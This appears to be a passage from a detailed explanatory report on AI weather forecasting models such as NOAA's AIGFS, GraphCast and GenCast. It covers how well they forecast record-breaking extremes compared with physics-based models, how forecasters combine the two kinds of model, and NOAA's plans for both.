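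Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared AI and physics-based forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. *Science Advances* published the paper on 29 April 2026, and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) announced it on 4 May.

### How the networks did on records

Zhang and colleagues counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond every ERA5 value for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. For example, if the highest January temperature in a cell in those years was 14 °C, a reading of 15 °C in January 2020 would be a heat record, even if the cell reaches 30 °C every July.

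The 2020 data contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside Antarctica. About one in 1,100 of the temperatures checked was a heat record. There were far fewer separate events, because one heatwave can set records in many neighbouring grid cells.

The study compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, with GraphCast and two other networks that make single forecasts, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. Across all weather in 2020, the networks mostly had a lower RMSE than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the lower RMSE at nearly every lead time. The gap was widest at short range and narrowed after about five days. Results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

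The networks' forecasts were also too cool in record heat, too warm in record cold and too weak in record wind. In two-day forecasts, the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. For HRES, the error on cold records hardly changed with the margin, and the model underestimated heat and wind records only slightly.

The main comparison may have favoured HRES a little. The researchers picked the records from ERA5 but scored HRES against its own analyses, which tend to be slightly less extreme at those places and times. They therefore also scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same ECMWF analyses, and HRES still did better.

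### A limit on the forecast, or blurring?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, told Carbon Brief that AI models are "relatively constrained to the range" of that data.

Blurring can produce much the same symptoms without any cap. Suppose forecast and real temperatures both follow a bell curve around normal, with a correlation of $\rho$. When the real departure from normal is $y$, the average forecast departure $\bar f$ is

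$$\bar f_{\text{full strength}} = \rho\,y, \qquad \bar f_{\text{blurred}} = \rho^2 y$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ and a real departure of 10 °C, the full-strength forecast is 1 °C too cool on average and the blurred one is 1.9 °C too cool. At 12 °C, the errors are 1.2 and 2.3 °C. The blurred forecast's error grows steadily as the heat becomes more extreme, although the forecast can still exceed the old record. A hard cap would make the error grow much faster, by a full degree for every extra degree of heat. Identifying a cap therefore requires checking the slope of the error growth as well as whether it is nearly linear.

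Other evidence from the study is mixed. The networks did worst against HRES in the first days, when forecasts are most accurate and blurring should matter least. But operational GraphCast also underestimated the records of 2020, even though its fine-tuning data included that year. Difficulty predicting values beyond the training data can't easily explain those errors, though rare events may have had little influence on the model's weights.

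### Withholding the strongest storms

Changing only the training data separates the two explanations more cleanly. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), using FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is missing from the historical record.

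They removed the training data for every moment from 1979 to 2015 when sea-level pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This was a quarter of the data, and it included roughly all storms of Category 3 and above, because stronger cyclones have lower pressure. For a control, they removed a random quarter of the data but kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each dataset, starting from random weights, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

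The control networks forecast these storms about as well as networks trained on all the data, though both made them somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong storms forecast pressures barely below 980 hPa, while the pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in training, these networks predicted that it would weaken towards the range of the training data.

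All the networks had the same design and training method, so blurring can't explain that difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the range of weather in the training data matters separately from blurring. Average scores didn't reveal the failure, because the networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather and weaker cyclones.

Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin at a time. Networks trained without strong storms in the western Pacific or the North Atlantic still forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms there, evidently because they had learned something from similar storms elsewhere. Deep winter storms outside the tropics didn't help in the same way, probably because they draw their energy from temperature contrasts rather than from condensing water.

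The result comes from one older network and one kind of weather, so it doesn't show how far beyond its training data GraphCast can forecast heat or cold. Sun and colleagues suggest using physics-based models to simulate storms stronger than any on record and adding them to the training data.

### Records that are new only locally

A local record may be ordinary somewhere else. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, makes this point about Dubai's rainfall in April 2024. In ERA5, a 100 km-wide area around the city received 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm for that area in the training data.

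GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS nevertheless forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, as Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. They then capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours in storms of the same type outside the Dubai area, left Dubai's own data unchanged, and fine-tuned GraphCast on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm but still had the right pattern of winds and pressure, and its global scores hardly changed. GraphCast had therefore relied on heavier storms elsewhere, a process the researchers call translocation, rather than extending a trend from weaker storms in Dubai.

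The same study shows the effect of blurring. Fuxi's five-day forecast for Dubai stayed below 33 mm of rain, but its one-day forecast reached 44 mm. A fixed limit at the local record would have constrained both forecasts.

GraphCast also underpredicted very heavy rain in five storms outside the tropics, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. The five storms each produced more than 90 mm in 12 hours, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm. The Dubai forecast doesn't show that AI has an advantage over physics-based models in such cases, because ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast that event well.

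Many of the records that Zhang and colleagues counted are probably new only locally, like Dubai's rain. A January temperature of 15 °C, for example, has many precedents in other places and months. Their study therefore broadly tests locally unusual weather, and only part of it concerns events with no close match in the training data.

### Missed records and false alarms

A test limited to observed records ignores false alarms, as the atmospheric-river study did, so it favours a model that forecasts records too often. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this and ran other checks. In one, they compared GraphCast and HRES on cases in which both had forecast a record, and HRES still scored better.

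Zhang then helped to re-examine the question with 2022 forecasts. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with operational GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer network, Aurora. All four models started from the same analyses, and the researchers used those analyses to score them. Converted to counts per 100 observed records, the results for HRES and GraphCast were:

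| Record | Model | Correctly forecast | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Cold | HRES | 51 | 49 | 43 |
| Cold | GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 18 |
| Wind | HRES | 38 | 62 | 62 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 9 | 91 | 19 |

These counts combine lead times from one to ten days. HRES caught far more records but raised many more false alarms. For someone acting directly on the heat forecasts, HRES is the better choice if a miss does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm. That threshold is about 1.2 times for cold and 1.5 times for wind. A city deciding whether to open cooling centres might well prefer HRES, while a company that loses money on every false alarm might prefer GraphCast.

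When Aurora, a newer network, forecast a heat record, it was right more often than GraphCast, but it still missed 73% of heat records and 90% of wind records.

HRES generally had the smallest errors when records were actually broken, but at longer lead times it did worst on a score that penalizes false alarms more heavily than misses. When Biegert and colleagues separated the information in each forecast from its systematic errors, they found that the models' forecasts contained roughly similar amounts of information about extremes. The networks differed from HRES mainly in how often and how strongly they forecast extremes.

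Statistical correction can recover some of that information. If forecasts just below the old record have often preceded a new record, a forecaster can issue a warning anyway. Biegert, Allen and colleagues applied such a correction to forecasts for 2020 in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026). Corrected GraphCast forecasts beat corrected HRES forecasts for every type of monthly record and every lead time tested. This is an upper estimate of the practical benefit, because they fitted the correction to the same data they used for scoring. They also used a 1.5-degree grid, which smooths out local peaks. On the finer grid of the 2022 study, HRES was best at short lead times even after correction.

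### Networks trained to give probabilities

There is now good evidence that networks that produce ensembles don't have similar trouble with record heat. Zhang and colleagues had expected that they would, because these networks train on the same history. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared Google's GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022.

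They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved this score for heat records by 24% and GenCast by 21%. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. The temperature in London on 19 July 2022 was higher than every ECMWF member predicted, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier.

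Much of ECMWF's disadvantage came from its ensemble being too narrow. After a standard statistical correction, only 9–16% of records were hotter than every ensemble member, about the same as for the AI models. The AI models still had better Brier scores.

The results depended heavily on the choice of reference. Only about half of the records in ERA5 were also records in ECMWF's operational analyses, and the AI models no longer led consistently when ERA5 was the reference. Station readings are more convincing. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the three-day Brier score for records by 10% and GenCast by 7%. However, about half of the station records were hotter than any member of the AI ensembles had forecast.

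Wessel and colleagues studied only heat in 2022, and their results do not rule out a limit on forecasting beyond the training range. But any such limit did not make these AI ensembles worse than ECMWF's at forecasting that year's heat records. Physics World reports that the *Science Advances* team is now evaluating probabilistic models too.

There is less evidence on other extremes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* found that two operational AI ensembles improved on ECMWF's ensemble by a larger percentage near tropical cyclones than over the whole globe. But the AI ensembles' storms were still about as strong as those in ERA5, even after fine-tuning on ECMWF's operational analyses. Fine-tuning on newer data therefore doesn't necessarily make a network's extremes match those data.

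### What carries over to AIGFS

None of these studies tested AIGFS. The closest substitute is operational GraphCast, which has the same training history as the network NOAA started from. NOAA then retrained that network, so GraphCast's 70% miss rate for heat records can't be used as an estimate for AIGFS, though it is a reason to test AIGFS.

AIGFS version 1.0 probably underestimates records too, since its training also rewarded blurred forecasts. Version 1.1 should forecast more records because of its new loss, probably with more false alarms, but changing the loss doesn't add examples of unprecedented weather to the training data. NOAA's additional data extend the range of examples somewhat, because they include the extreme heatwave of summer 2021 in the Pacific Northwest.

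The good results for GenCast and WeatherNext 2 don't apply to AIGEFS, which uses copies of a network designed for single forecasts. If the AIGEFS members are too similar in the first week, more record-breaking values will fall outside their range.

NOAA's physics-based model, GFS, also differs from ECMWF's HRES. GFS has a grid spacing of 13 km, compared with about 9 km for HRES, and may miss more records. If it does, AIGFS could do worse than HRES on records and still match GFS.

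A direct test would count both NOAA models' hits, misses and false alarms for records set after AIGFS's training data end, preferably at weather stations. Running versions 1.0 and 1.1 on the same events would help identify the cause of any shortfall. If version 1.1 removed most of the shortfall, blurring was probably the cause. If its forecasts still levelled off near the old records, the range of the training data would be a more likely cause.

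## How forecasters use the models alongside physics-based ones

Anyone who downloads AIGFS files gets the model's unadjusted forecasts, including any that miss record-breaking weather. For an official US forecast, a forecaster compares AIGFS with other, mostly physics-based models, often after a statistical blend has combined the models' output.

### From NOAA's computers to a forecaster's screen

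Forecasters can access all three AI systems at any time. Jacob Carley of the Environmental Modeling Center called the suite "another tool in the forecaster's toolbox" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As massive winter storm hits, NWS has been using new AI-powered forecasts* (2026).

Weather Service forecasters do much of their work in AWIPS, software that overlays model output with satellite and radar images. An image in the National Weather Service's interview with Hogsett shows AIGEFS and Google's ensemble together for Tropical Storm Gabrielle in 2025, before AIGEFS was operational. The image comes from an experimental cloud version of AWIPS at the National Hurricane Center.

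According to the times NSF Unidata gives, a forecaster at 17:00 UTC has the 12:00 UTC AIGFS run but only the 06:00 UTC HGEFS run. If the two disagree about a storm, the newer observations used in the AIGFS run may entirely explain the difference.

In WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026), Carley told Radio IQ that NOAA had no plans to run the AI models more than four times a day. More runs would add little as long as GDAS makes a new analysis only every six hours.

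Forecasters used the new suite in January 2026 for a winter storm that threatened a 2,000-mile swath of the country with snow, sleet and ice. Carl Schreck of North Carolina State University told the Inquirer that a 75% chance of sleet is more certain if it comes from 300 forecasts out of 400 than from 30 out of 40. For $M$ independent forecasts and a probability $p$, the typical sampling error is

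$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

For a probability of 75%, the standard error is 6.8 percentage points with 40 forecasts and 2.2 with 400. Going from the 31 members of GEFS to the 62 of HGEFS would reduce it from 7.8 to 5.5 points if the members' errors were independent. The actual reduction is smaller because the members share some of their errors.

AIGFS also has no field for sleet or freezing rain, so a forecaster must infer them from temperature. Freezing rain forms when snow melts in a warm layer and then falls through a shallow layer of freezing air. The lowest three AIGFS pressure levels are roughly 100, 750 and 1,500 metres up, so the top of a cold layer 400 metres deep would fall between the lowest two. Forecasters still needed a model with more levels to predict that storm's ice.

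### When forecasters trust an AI model

The Weather Prediction Center forecasts the weather pattern for the whole country. On 3 January 2026, its forecaster, Santorelli, had to decide how quickly a disturbance from the Pacific would move into the Southwest. Canada's global model predicted a faster arrival than GFS and the European and British models did. The center's *Extended Forecast Discussion* (2026) reports that the AI models also predicted a slower arrival than the Canadian model, which raised confidence that the Canadian model was wrong.

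Santorelli still built the forecast from a blend of the GFS and ECMWF's physics-based model, and used the AI models as supporting evidence. The discussion refers to the AI models only as a group, so it doesn't show how much AIGFS contributed.

That evidence was probably weaker than the number of models makes it seem, because AI models often start from NOAA's or ECMWF's analyses. If Canada's own analysis made the Canadian forecast too fast, the AI models would have agreed with GFS and ECMWF partly because they started from the same analyses.

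The clearest account of when to discount AIGFS is general advice that Carley gave WVTF. Asked about the mountains of western Virginia, Carley said the new models are too coarse to handle terrain. For a nor'easter, a strong storm along the East Coast, Carley said a forecaster could take the track from AIGFS and fill in the rest from local knowledge and higher-resolution physics-based models.

Suppose AIGFS forecasts 1 °C for a grid cell with an average height of 700 metres. If air cools by 6.5 °C per kilometre, a valley at 400 metres will be at about 3 °C and a ridge at 1,200 metres at about −2 °C. The valley gets rain and the ridge gets snow, even if the AIGFS forecast for the cell is exactly right.

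Canada has automated much the same division of labour. The Meteorological Service of Canada scheduled a new version of its global physics-based model for 20 May 2026, with an AI model steering the large-scale weather through spectral nudging. In its simplest form, this method adjusts each wave in the physics-based forecast by

$$x_k \leftarrow x_k + \alpha_k\,(a_k - x_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the wave in the physics-based forecast, $a_k$ is the same wave in the AI forecast, and $\alpha_k$ sets the strength of the pull. Large waves get a positive $\alpha_k$ and small ones get zero, so local detail still comes from the equations. If a large wave has a height of 80 metres in the physics-based forecast and 100 in the AI forecast, an $\alpha_k$ of 0.25 changes it to 85.

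The new version also makes the Canadian model a less independent check on AI models. In January, Santorelli could compare AI models with a Canadian model that didn't use one, but the new version does.

For hurricane forecasting, Cangialosi's *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do* rates the AI models from Google and ECMWF as good for track and intensity but not for analysing a storm's environment, the surrounding conditions that help it strengthen or weaken. It rates global physics-based models as good for track and environment. A forecaster might therefore take the predicted strength from an AI model and use GFS to check whether the surrounding winds make it plausible.

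Physics-based ensembles remain prominent in longer-range outlooks. The Climate Prediction Center's *Prognostic Discussion for 6 to 10 and 8 to 14 day outlooks* (2026), issued on 9 November, opened with the agreement among the ECMWF, GEFS and Canadian ensembles. AIGFS's advantage over GFS should be useful at that range, but its single forecast doesn't give forecasters the probabilities they need for these outlooks.

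Schreck expects forecasters to remain necessary because someone has to make sense of all the models. That work takes staff, and the Inquirer reports that the Weather Service lost hundreds of employees to firings, resignations and retirements. NOAA has pledged to refill many of the jobs.

### The National Blend of Models

AIGFS also reaches official forecasts through the National Blend of Models (NBM), which statistically corrects and combines forecasts from many models. Local forecast offices commonly start from the blend and edit it.

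Version 5.0 of the NBM added AIGFS and ECMWF's AIFS. It went live on 5 May 2026, according to NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026). The National Weather Service's *Upgrade of National Blend of Models Guidance effective April 30, 2026* (2026) lists AIGFS as an input for temperature, wind speed and, except over Guam, precipitation. It doesn't list AIGEFS or HGEFS. The blend still includes physics-based forecasts from GEFS, ECMWF and Canada, now at higher resolution.

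The notice doesn't explain why the AI ensembles are missing. Adding HGEFS would be awkward because half of its members come from GEFS, which the blend already uses. AIGEFS would bring new forecasts, but Collier found that adding it made a blend worse at predicting sudden changes in wind power.

The blend relies heavily on a correction called quantile mapping. It replaces a forecast with the observed value that is equally unusual:

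$$x' = F_o^{-1}\big(F_m(x)\big)$$

Here $F_m(x)$ is the share of the model's past forecasts at or below $x$, and $F_o^{-1}$ gives the observed value with the same share of observations at or below it. If a model forecasts wind above 10 metres per second on one day in ten, but the real wind exceeds 13 on one day in ten, the correction turns a forecast of 10 into 13.

This correction can restore some of the strength that blurring removes, but it can't move a storm to the right place. It can also be wrong after an upgrade. If AIGFS version 1.1 forecasts 13 on a day when version 1.0 would have forecast 10, a correction based on version 1.0 might raise it to 16 or 17. NOAA can avoid this by running the new version on past dates or waiting until it has enough new forecasts.

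Averaging the corrected forecasts lowers the predicted speed of strong winds again. NOAA found that the previous version of the blend underpredicted strong winds several days ahead. Version 5.0 therefore uses a value further from the average when the forecast is unusual for the place.

AIGFS probably has little influence on the blend because it supplies one forecast, whereas an ensemble can supply dozens. In a blend of 100 equally weighted forecasts, a 10 °C error in one moves the average by 0.1 °C. For precipitation, the blend gives higher-resolution models more weight, so AIGFS, with its 28-km grid, presumably gets less.

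Forecasters still have to check the blend. On 28 July 2026, the National Weather Service's *Upgrade of the National Blend of Models (NBM) to version 5.0.14* (2026) announced a fix for anomalous temperatures and dew points, which were a particular problem near coasts and the Great Lakes and when the seasons changed. NOAA planned to address seasonal biases further in version 5.1, due in fall 2026.

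### What the AI systems need from physics-based ones

NOAA designed AIGFS to complement GFS, according to Shi (2026), who notes that AI models make different kinds of errors and do better on some variables than on others. NOAA also has a more basic reason to keep the older models:

| What NOAA needs | Where it comes from | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting analyses | GDAS | AIGFS, AIGEFS, HGEFS |
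| Varied starting states | GEFS | AIGEFS, HGEFS |
| Training data | ERA5, ECMWF and GDAS analyses | AIGFS, AIGEFS |
| 31 physics-based members | GEFS | HGEFS |
| Cloud, visibility, gusts and other missing fields | GFS and regional models | forecasters |
| Detail finer than 28 km | regional models | forecasters |

GEFS also depends on GFS and GDAS. According to *Overview of GFSv17* (Thomas, 2025), GDAS runs 80 ensemble members on a grid of about 25 km, and GEFS is one of several systems that take their starting or boundary conditions from the global system.

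Switching off a model can therefore remove products that seem unrelated to it. When NOAA shut down the regional North American Mesoscale model (NAM) on 3 November 2026, pilots lost the text tables of winds and temperatures at different altitudes. The tables had used NAM data, according to AIN's *NWS Retired Text-Based Winds and Temperatures Aloft Tables for U.S. Nov 3* (2026). Retiring GFS and GDAS would disrupt far more, including AIGFS.

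NOAA's next global AI ensemble will have similar dependencies. NOAA's *What is Project EAGLE?* describes a new version trained on 42 years of ERA5 and then fine-tuned on four and a half years of GDAS analyses.

Researchers are trying to make AI forecasts less dependent on operational starting conditions. NOAA's *HRRRCast* credits Slivinski and colleagues with a first attempt, in 2025, to separate the two. ECMWF's AI-DOP project aims to forecast without the analysis altogether.

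NOAA's modelling office also plans to use AI in making the analysis. *Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using an AI model to produce the short forecast that data assimilation corrects. This would save computing, but the analysis would retain more of the AI model's errors where observations are sparse, and developers might then train the next model on that analysis. Physics-based forecasts or independent observations would help developers notice those errors.

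### When observations are lost or an analysis is wrong

Losing observations hurts both kinds of model. In the earlier thermometer example, losing the thermometer would leave the analysis with a typical error of 2 °C instead of about 0.9 °C. If errors double every two days, both GFS and AIGFS lose

$$2 \times \log_2\frac{2}{0.894} \approx 2.3\ \text{days}$$

of useful forecast at that point. The real loss would usually be smaller, because nearby stations and satellites provide some of the same information. Over an ocean, where few other instruments measure the air directly, it could be more serious. If the outage continued, each short forecast would start from an analysis that had received less correction, and errors would build up.

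A faulty analysis affects GFS and AIGFS somewhat differently. Suppose bad satellite data make the noon analysis 2 °C too warm over part of the Pacific, but the 6 a.m. analysis was correct. GFS starts with air that is too warm. AIGFS receives both analyses, so its input also contains a false warming of 2 °C in six hours, and the network may continue that warming in the forecast.

Staff may have removed the bad data by 6 p.m., but the next AIGFS run still uses the noon analysis as its earlier state, so its input contains a false cooling. The bad analysis therefore enters two AIGFS runs directly. Some of the error can also reach the 6 p.m. analysis through the short forecast, and that error affects GFS as well.

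GFS applies its equations to whatever starting state it receives. If the false warmth doesn't match the winds, the model produces waves that spread the imbalance over the following hours. A network's response depends on its training examples, and it might pull an odd state back towards familiar weather. Similarly, networks that Sun and colleagues trained without strong cyclones weakened the storms in their starting states. Pulling the state back would help the forecast if the extreme was a data error but harm it if the extreme was real.

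The ensembles might not reveal a fault in the starting states, because GEFS and AIGEFS share those states. All 62 HGEFS members could have the same fault and still agree closely. Comparing them with ECMWF's forecasts, which start from a separate analysis, would be a better check, but it wouldn't help much if both centres had lost data from the same satellite.

A long-term loss of observations would also affect the networks' next round of fine-tuning, which would use analyses made from less data, while the equations in GFS would stay the same. The National Weather Service used four years of GDAS analyses for version 1.1, so even several months of affected analyses could make up a noticeable share of the training data.

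Private companies now supply some observations. Climavision, for example, puts radars on water towers and tall buildings to fill gaps in government coverage. These radars can detect shallow bands of snow that more distant radars miss, which should help a regional model more than AIGFS. Former NOAA administrator Rick Spinrad asked in the Inquirer what would happen if a sole provider lost its funding or changed its product, a risk that also applies to the AI forecasts.

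### New physics-based models

NOAA is still investing heavily in physics-based models. On 3 November 2026 it launched the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS), which has a 3-km grid. At 40° latitude, about 65 RRFS cells fit inside one AIGFS cell, so RRFS can represent individual thunderstorms that AIGFS averages into their surroundings.

NOAA also built smoke, dust and fire-weather forecasts into RRFS. The RRFS ensemble, REFS, uses the same 3-km grid to estimate the chance of local events such as severe hail or a flash flood. AIGFS produces none of the fields needed to forecast smoke or hail.

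RRFS replaced older regional models, including NAM, which had run since about 2005 (Wulfeck, 2026, *NOAA shuts down longtime and at times controversial model*). The launch came two months later than planned. Turner, a NOAA researcher, had given the date as 31 August in slides for an energy-industry group. Turner also wrote that the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), another 3-km model, would keep running until RRFS version 2 was ready.

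Version 17 of GFS would be a larger change. The National Weather Service's *Soliciting Public Comments through May 15, 2026 on the Proposed Upgrade* (2026) proposed launching it in October 2026 with a grid spacing of 9 km instead of 13 km. As a rule, halving the spacing takes eight times as much computing, so the finer grid alone would roughly triple the amount of computing a forecast needs.

The new version would connect the atmosphere to models of the land, ocean, sea ice and waves, so a hurricane could cool the water beneath it and then weaken. Developers also revised the formulas for wind shear and added sea spray, partly to improve hurricane intensity. The physics-based model, like the neural networks, can produce impossible values, so another change removes negative amounts of water and other substances carried by the wind.

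The new GDAS would also start assimilating snow-depth reports, satellite measurements of sea level and sea ice, and readings from drifting ocean floats. AIGFS has no variables for snow cover or the ocean, so these data could help it only by improving the atmospheric analysis.

October passed with no apparent launch of version 17. The Weather Service had said it would give 30 days' notice of the change, but no notice seems to have appeared by early December, so version 16 is presumably still running. A related request for comments, the National Weather Service's *Soliciting Public Comments through May 16, 2026, on the Termination* (2026), was vaguer about timing, describing version 17 as in "active development" and due to become operational "in the future".

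NOAA's longer-term goal is a global system with a 3-km grid and a new analysis every hour. By the same rule, going from 13 km to 3 km would take about 80 times as much computing per forecast. Du and colleagues call this goal the "modeling moonshot", and their strategy leaves timelines and resources for later plans.

### HRRR-Cast, a regional AI model

NOAA is also testing HRRR-Cast, a neural network for local weather that imitates HRRR on the same 3-km grid. *HRRRCast* (Abdi, Jankov and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which NOAA's Global Systems Laboratory trained on three years of HRRR analyses and gave to the Weather Service for testing. NOAA called HRRR-Cast its first experimental regional AI system.

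For version 2, the laboratory used four years of data and built a nine-member ensemble. NOAA reported better forecasts of storm position and intensity, and said the model still ran several orders of magnitude faster than physics-based ones. That speed would make a much larger ensemble practical.

Version 3 was already running experimentally when Turner prepared the slides. Its training emphasised radar reflectivity, which indicates how heavily rain or hail is falling, and was designed to produce an ensemble whose spread matched its errors. Turner warned that the individual members don't have realistic storm structure, because the model wasn't trained to produce it.

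This limits how forecasters could use it. If six of the nine members predict heavy rain over a town, the ensemble may still give a useful estimate of the risk. But forecasters also look at a storm's shape and rotation to judge whether it is more likely to bring a tornado or a broad line of damaging wind, and they would need HRRR or RRFS for that. The developers also hadn't yet focused on forecasts of low-level wind or sunlight, which wind and solar operators need most.

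HRRR-Cast isn't ready to replace either physics-based model, and it depends on HRRR, which NOAA plans to retire. Developers will then probably have to retrain the network on RRFS analyses, which at first will cover a much shorter period than the four years they used for version 2.
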